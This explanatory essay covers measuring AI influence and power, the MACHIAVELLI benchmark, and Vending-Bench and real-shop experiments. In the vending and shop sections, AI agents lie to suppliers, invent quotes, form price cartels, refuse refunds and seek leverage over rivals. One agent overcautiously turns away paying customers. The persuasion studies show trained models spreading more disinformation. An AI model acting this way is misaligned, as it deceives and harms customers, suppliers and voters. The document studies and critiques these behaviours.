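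Reposts come closer to measuring an effect than follower counts do, but they can also mislead. People who follow one another tend to have similar tastes, so two friends may repeat the same joke without either having influenced the other. In 2009, Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied how a mobile service spread through a network of about 27 million instant-messaging users. They compared people whose friends had adopted the service with similar people whose friends hadn't. Earlier methods, which didn't account for this similarity, overestimated the influence of friends by 300% to 700%, or four to eight times its actual size.

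Matching similar people corrects only for traits the researchers know about. A platform could do better by hiding an account's posts from a random tenth of its followers and comparing what the two groups did next. Researchers also use random assignment to test whether AI systems can persuade people. The platform's experiment would still cover only that account's followers, and only the behaviour that the platform records. An agent rewarded for having followers could also buy them.

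### Power labels in text games

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues built MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power, among other things, in text adventure games. It has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes, and in each scene the player chooses from a list of actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain how the benchmark scores power. Each scene gets a number for each of four things: physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being, and effects on social status. The power score adds up these numbers over a whole playthrough, then averages over many playthroughs:

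Power = average of (*E*<sub>watts</sub> + *E*<sub>money</sub> + *E*<sub>well-being</sub> + *E*<sub>influence</sub>)

Adding the four together sets an exchange rate between money and social status. The formula also sums over scenes, so an agent that survives longer may score higher without being more powerful at any given moment. Dahl's *p*<sub>2</sub> requires knowing what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Researchers could find this out by reloading a scene in the game, but the labels describe only the path the player took.

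Pan and colleagues used language models to label half a million scenes because labelling them by hand would have been slow. They reported that the models' labels matched the combined opinion of several experts better than human annotators' labels did. This is reasonable evidence that the labels reflect experts' judgments of individual scenes, but it doesn't show that the experts' numbers measure power over the rest of the story.

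Mujtaba and colleagues later trained a small language model to recognise the labelled behaviours, leaving out training examples on which human annotators disagreed. It was right 88.8% of the time on average and caught 89.6% of the cases it was trained to find. These averages cover behaviours such as lying and stealing as well as power-seeking. They may also overstate the model's reliability if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions seek power, and a classifier catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags 11% of the other 950. It would flag about 150 actions, and roughly 70% of those would be false alarms.

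The researchers used these classifiers to steer game-playing agents without retraining them, and tested the agents on ten games. They scaled all scores except game points so that an agent choosing at random would score 100.

| Agent | Game points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained only to win points | 29.7 | 164 |
| Same agent, half steered by classifiers | 15.6 | 96 |
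| LLaMA 2, a small language model | 12.8 | 101 |

The agent that learned to win points gained much more power than the random one, and steering removed the extra power along with most of the extra points. This could mean that power is useful for many goals, that adventure game writers like to reward heroes who become rich and important, or that better players get through more scenes. LLaMA 2, already an old model in 2025, played barely better than chance, so its average power score is weak evidence of what a capable language model would do.

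### Influence with a stated scope

Developers can measure influence well if the question is narrow enough. Suppose a bank wants to know how much an AI assistant influences the bank's loan officers. It could hide the assistant's recommendation for a random half of 1,000 applications that the assistant favours. If the officers approve 80% of the applications with a visible recommendation and 60% of the others, the assistant's power over approvals is 0.2, give or take about 0.06. That figure applies only to these officers, this kind of recommendation and the months of the trial.

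The same trial could miss a much larger influence. If the assistant persuaded the bank's directors to relax their lending policy, approvals would rise in both halves, and the difference between them might not change. To detect that, the bank would need to compare itself with similar banks, and there may be few of those. Influence is therefore easier to measure over many small, separate decisions than over rare decisions that affect everyone at once, but people who worry about powerful AI systems worry mostly about the rare ones.

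Narrow measurements also can't be added into a total. The bank's 0.2 can't be combined with an assistant's 0.5 over town councillors unless somebody decides how many loans are worth one vote on a cycle lane. By Baldwin's account, Dahl once worked out how to distinguish some 14,000 types of influence. Dahl also allowed for one comparison that doesn't require weighing one type against another. If A can get every response that B can, and at least one more, A has the wider scope. Such clear cases are rare, as they are in Tarsney's comparisons of power.

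Even a correct measure of influence could be a bad reward. An agent can increase *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> by raising *p*<sub>1</sub>, which means getting better at persuading or helping people, or by lowering *p*<sub>2</sub>, which means making people less likely to act without it. Suppose nurses check a patient's allergies 80% of the time when an assistant reminds them and 30% of the time when it doesn't. After a year of relying on the reminders, they might check only 5% of the time without one. The assistant's influence would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75, but patients would be no safer with the reminders than before, and they would be in more danger whenever the system failed.

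## What AI agents do when money or persuasion is the score

AI agents told to earn as much as they can have lied to suppliers, fixed prices with rivals and refused refunds. They did most of this in simulations, and the top earner in the best-known simulation did not lie. Researchers have also trained models to win over an audience, and most of those models became less truthful.

The experiments with shops instructed agents to pursue a score rather than training them to. Instructions don't change an agent's habits, so the agents' behaviour showed what their existing habits allow. Training does change those habits, and the change can persist after the instruction is removed.

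### A vending machine for a year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has a year to make as much money as possible. The agent finds wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year, which is more than the agent starts with. If the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

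The score is the bank balance on the last day. Unsold stock doesn't count, so nobody has to value it. The agent is told that only this balance matters, and in the version of the instructions used for Claude Opus 4.7, it was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. That is about $173 a day, or roughly four times what the best model has averaged. The rules set no upper limit, because the agent chooses what to sell and can always look for a cheaper supplier or a product that people will pay more for, but in practice a single machine can serve only so many customers.

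In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, which makes price-fixing tempting, though an agent can earn even more by being the first to break the agreement. Suppose two agents buy cans of soda for $1 each and 100 customers want one. If both charge $3, each sells 50 cans and makes $100. If one drops its price to $2.90, it sells all 100 and makes $190, while the other makes nothing. If they keep undercutting each other until both charge $1.10, each makes $5.

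### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in the solo version. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much, once paying one that had already gone out of business. Opus 4.6 had the opposite fault. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it got its rivals in the arena to raise the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock.

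Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists similar conduct by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. The conduct includes lying about having paid refunds and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Control over a rival is a form of power, and here the agents sought it as a way to make money. Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced AI systems to behave like this, although they had larger stakes in mind than soda sales.

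OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat Opus 4.7 in the arena while behaving much better. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also made up competing offers when it bargained with suppliers, whereas the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real, according to Andon Labs' later *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-5.5 took part in some price-fixing, however. When each model played alone, it averaged $7,524, well behind Opus 4.7's $10,937.

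Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, although it still fixed prices, and in one case raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after an agreement with two rivals. Its lower earnings don't show that honesty cost it money, because most of its mistakes had nothing to do with honesty. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much cash as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also often left the machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

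Memory problems may partly explain why Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it had to condense its records more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. It earned more at a lower setting, but still less than Opus 4.7. Bargaining is the only weakness of Opus 4.8 that honesty might explain. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and it cited some rival offers that did not exist.

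Claude Fable 5 followed in June, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls its conduct a partial step back. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a cheaper competing quote, and it planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In five arena runs, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In 24 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that large in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than double.

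Despite all this, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the arena.

### Opus 5 and after

News reports conflicted on how Claude Opus 5 performed in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents $11,182 as its average balance in a competition against other models, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average over five solo runs. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won the competitive round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

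Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 noted at one point in its reasoning that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements. The agents could report one another to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened. TechRepublic compares this with companies whose procedures for raising a concern never change anything.

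In September Andon Labs tested three more models. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it was paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts for months. xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded a policy in its own notes of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

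Opus 5.5 improved in one respect. It considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time.

### Whether cheating paid

The table shows how much models earned alone and how they behaved in either version of the test.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
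| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, refused nearly all refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, refused all refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid all refunds |

The models at the top and bottom of the table are both honest. A model can therefore do very well without lying, but the table can't show whether lying helps, because the models also differ in how well they plan, remember and spot fraud. Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7 means little, because Opus 5's average is uncertain by about $2,100 either way. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6 Sol by $1,087, but a simulated year cost $810 in fees for Astra and $104 for Sol, and subtracting those fees cuts the lead to $381.

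Refusing refunds saved surprisingly little money. Over the six arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, a difference of about $108 a game, but GPT-5.6 Sol still finished around $400 ahead. In one run, Opus 5 had reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. If a real vending company ignored them, its customers might dispute the charges with their banks.

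Lying to suppliers probably paid better. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and had asked for a lower price without success. It then told a different supplier that it was paying $1.00, which the supplier matched, a saving of $350 on every 1,000 cans. An honest request might have got the same discount, but the agent had no reason to find out.

Cartels can raise an agent's balance without improving its rank. In the soda example, each agent makes $95 more by fixing the price than by fighting a price war, but neither gets ahead of the other. Scoring agents on their rank in the arena instead of on dollars would therefore give them less reason to form cartels but more reason to sabotage one another.

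A better test than comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would be to run the same model many times, half of them with an instruction not to lie or collude. If the model obeyed, the difference in average balance between the two sets of runs would show roughly how much it gained from misconduct.

### Customers who do not exist

The obvious defence of these agents is that they hurt nobody, because the customers weren't real. Fable 5's reasoning about whether to withhold a refund included this point. The instructions also said that only the balance mattered. People who bluff at poker or betray an ally in a board game aren't usually dishonest at work, and the same may be true of an AI model that plays to win a game.

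But poker players have all agreed to a game that includes bluffing. The vending instructions set the highest balance as the goal without explicitly allowing lying, and many people would assume it wasn't allowed. GPT-5.5 played the same game and paid its refunds, so the instructions did not make misconduct unavoidable, though they may well have encouraged it.

The defence also depends on agents being able to tell when they are in a simulation. An agent that runs a shop through emails and a bank's website sees much the same text whether or not there are people at the other end. If it behaves well only when it believes the customers are real, it will sometimes cheat real customers by mistake. It may also believe it is in a simulation because that excuses bad behaviour. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered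 proposing it under the name of market stabilisation.

Models also differed in the reasons they gave for behaving well. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it usually seemed worried about consequences such as breaking the simulation's rules and getting reported. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than the short-term gains from collusion. A model that behaves well because it fears punishment might behave badly in a shop where nobody checks. Fable 5 would lie and collude, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to persuade it. Andon Labs speculates that the model was avoiding the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

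Some people see nothing to correct in this behavior, because human traders often exaggerate rival offers and a business may want an assistant that bargains hard. That is a fair defense of bluffing, but not of forming cartels, which is illegal, or of keeping goods without paying. A model that lies could also affect many more suppliers than a human trader who lies for one firm, because thousands of shops could be using the same model.

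A clear rule might prevent much of this. In a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, according to TechRepublic. A shop owner could similarly forbid false quotes and price agreements, but would still have good reason to check the emails.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early attempt to have an AI agent sell real goods. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. By August 2025, there were seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay people to restock. Lichtenberg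 (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the idea had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year of the first machine.

In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put one agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. This is the best-known failure in a real shop, and it doesn't look like greed. Another agent, Luna, lost most of its $100,000 running a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, where it had more ordinary problems, such as the rent.

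These shops do not show that agents stay honest when the customers are real. Project Vend used a much older model than the ones that formed cartels. Its customers were also unusual, because people who work at an AI company know that an AI runs the shop and may enjoy testing it. With a single vending machine in the building, the agent also had no competitor to fix prices with.

In Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, newer models ran real businesses for profit. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date because that would be a false statement about identity. GPT-6.2 Astra was so cautious that it would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers,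 including one who wanted a Santa who was available in time.

Neon's false birth dates and the false invoices an agent sent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment show that agents can be dishonest outside a simulation. Neither agent profited. Fable 5.2's refusal is encouraging after Fable 5's cartels, but Fable 5.2 is a later model, and the competition's rules on refunds and sales emails had removed some temptations.

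### Training a model to win an audience

Vending-Bench cannot show what a money score does in training, because nobody trains the models on their vending balances. Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave because their developers' training rewarded misbehaviour, but outsiders can't check this without seeing that training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training with a similar kind of score on a small scale, by training models to compete for customers, voters and readers.

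They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the sales task, a model read the description of a real electronics product and wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each played by another language model with its own short biography, commented on the pitches and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the first model to make the majority's choice more likely. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, which told it more about why a pitch had won. In that version, it had to reduce

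*L* = −log *p*(winning pitch) − Σ log *p*(comment)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the text, and the sum covers all twenty customers. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the pitch is true. The other tasks worked the same way, with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained original on products, candidates and articles it had not seen. A win rate of 50% means that the simulated audience had no preference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked the messages for false or misleading claims, and human evaluators checked its accuracy. These are the results for the models that also learned from comments:

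| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows. The largest rise was on social media, where Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled. In one case, the model inflated the number of deaths reported in an article. The models had instructions to stay truthful, which may have limited the damage but did not prevent it.

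The paper's headline figures, which sound more dramatic than its table, are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of the contests. The increases in deception are relative to small starting numbers. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or from about 23 to about 27 in a set of 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to about 49, is too large to be chance.

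All the pairs except the social media one also combine different experiments. The 6.3% comes from the version of Llama trained only on winning pitches, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from the version that also learned from comments. In the election pair, the vote share comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. That mismatch understates the problem, because the version of Llama that gained 4.9 points in vote share had 26.2% more disinformation, not 22.3%.

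El and Zou also report a strong correlation between winning more and misbehaving more in eight of ten cases. But each model had only three versions, one untrained and two trained, so each correlation rests on very few data points. Two results do not fit the pattern. When Qwen trained only on winning sales pitches, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On social media, Llama won more often after training, while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

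Deception can't explain most of the improvement in sales either. After training, 2.60% of Llama's pitches were misleading. Even if every one of them had won over every customer, when an honest pitch would have won half, that would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, most of the gain came from pitches that were more appealing without being misleading. By the same calculation, deception explains at most 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media.

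Developers may be able to remove the misleading messages without losing much of the gain, which makes the rise in deception less worrying. But it is also more worrying because they would have to look for those messages, since the win rate would hardly change if they did nothing.

The audience was simulated, but the improvement carried over to people in the one case the researchers tested. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the original, and picked the one that made them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. But they were not spending their own money, and they never received the product. A real buyer who finds that a camera isn't waterproof after all can return it. If a developer waited a month and counted only the sales that customers had not returned, the score would penalize some of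 the lies, but not the ones that buyers never discover.

### Persuading voters

Political persuasion lacks even that protection, because people cannot return a vote. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model that tried to change their minds, and the researchers then compared their views with those of a control group. This comparison measures influence in Dahl's sense, though only over opinions that people state in a survey.

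The researchers made models up to 27% more persuasive with instructions and up to 51% more persuasive by training them for persuasion. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the message to the individual. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that sounded like them. The team checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

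Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar reliance on factual claims in 2025, when they had models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for their opponents. Models on both sides were trying to persuade people, so that goal can't be the only cause of the errors. The difference may come from the text the models were trained on.

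Neither result shows that the false claims were what persuaded people. In the American experiment, the model arguing for Kamala Harris made fewer false claims than the one arguing for Donald Trump, and it moved opposing voters further. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of true claims and start making false ones. If so, a developer could check each claim before the model sends it and remove the false ones, perhaps with little loss of persuasive effect.
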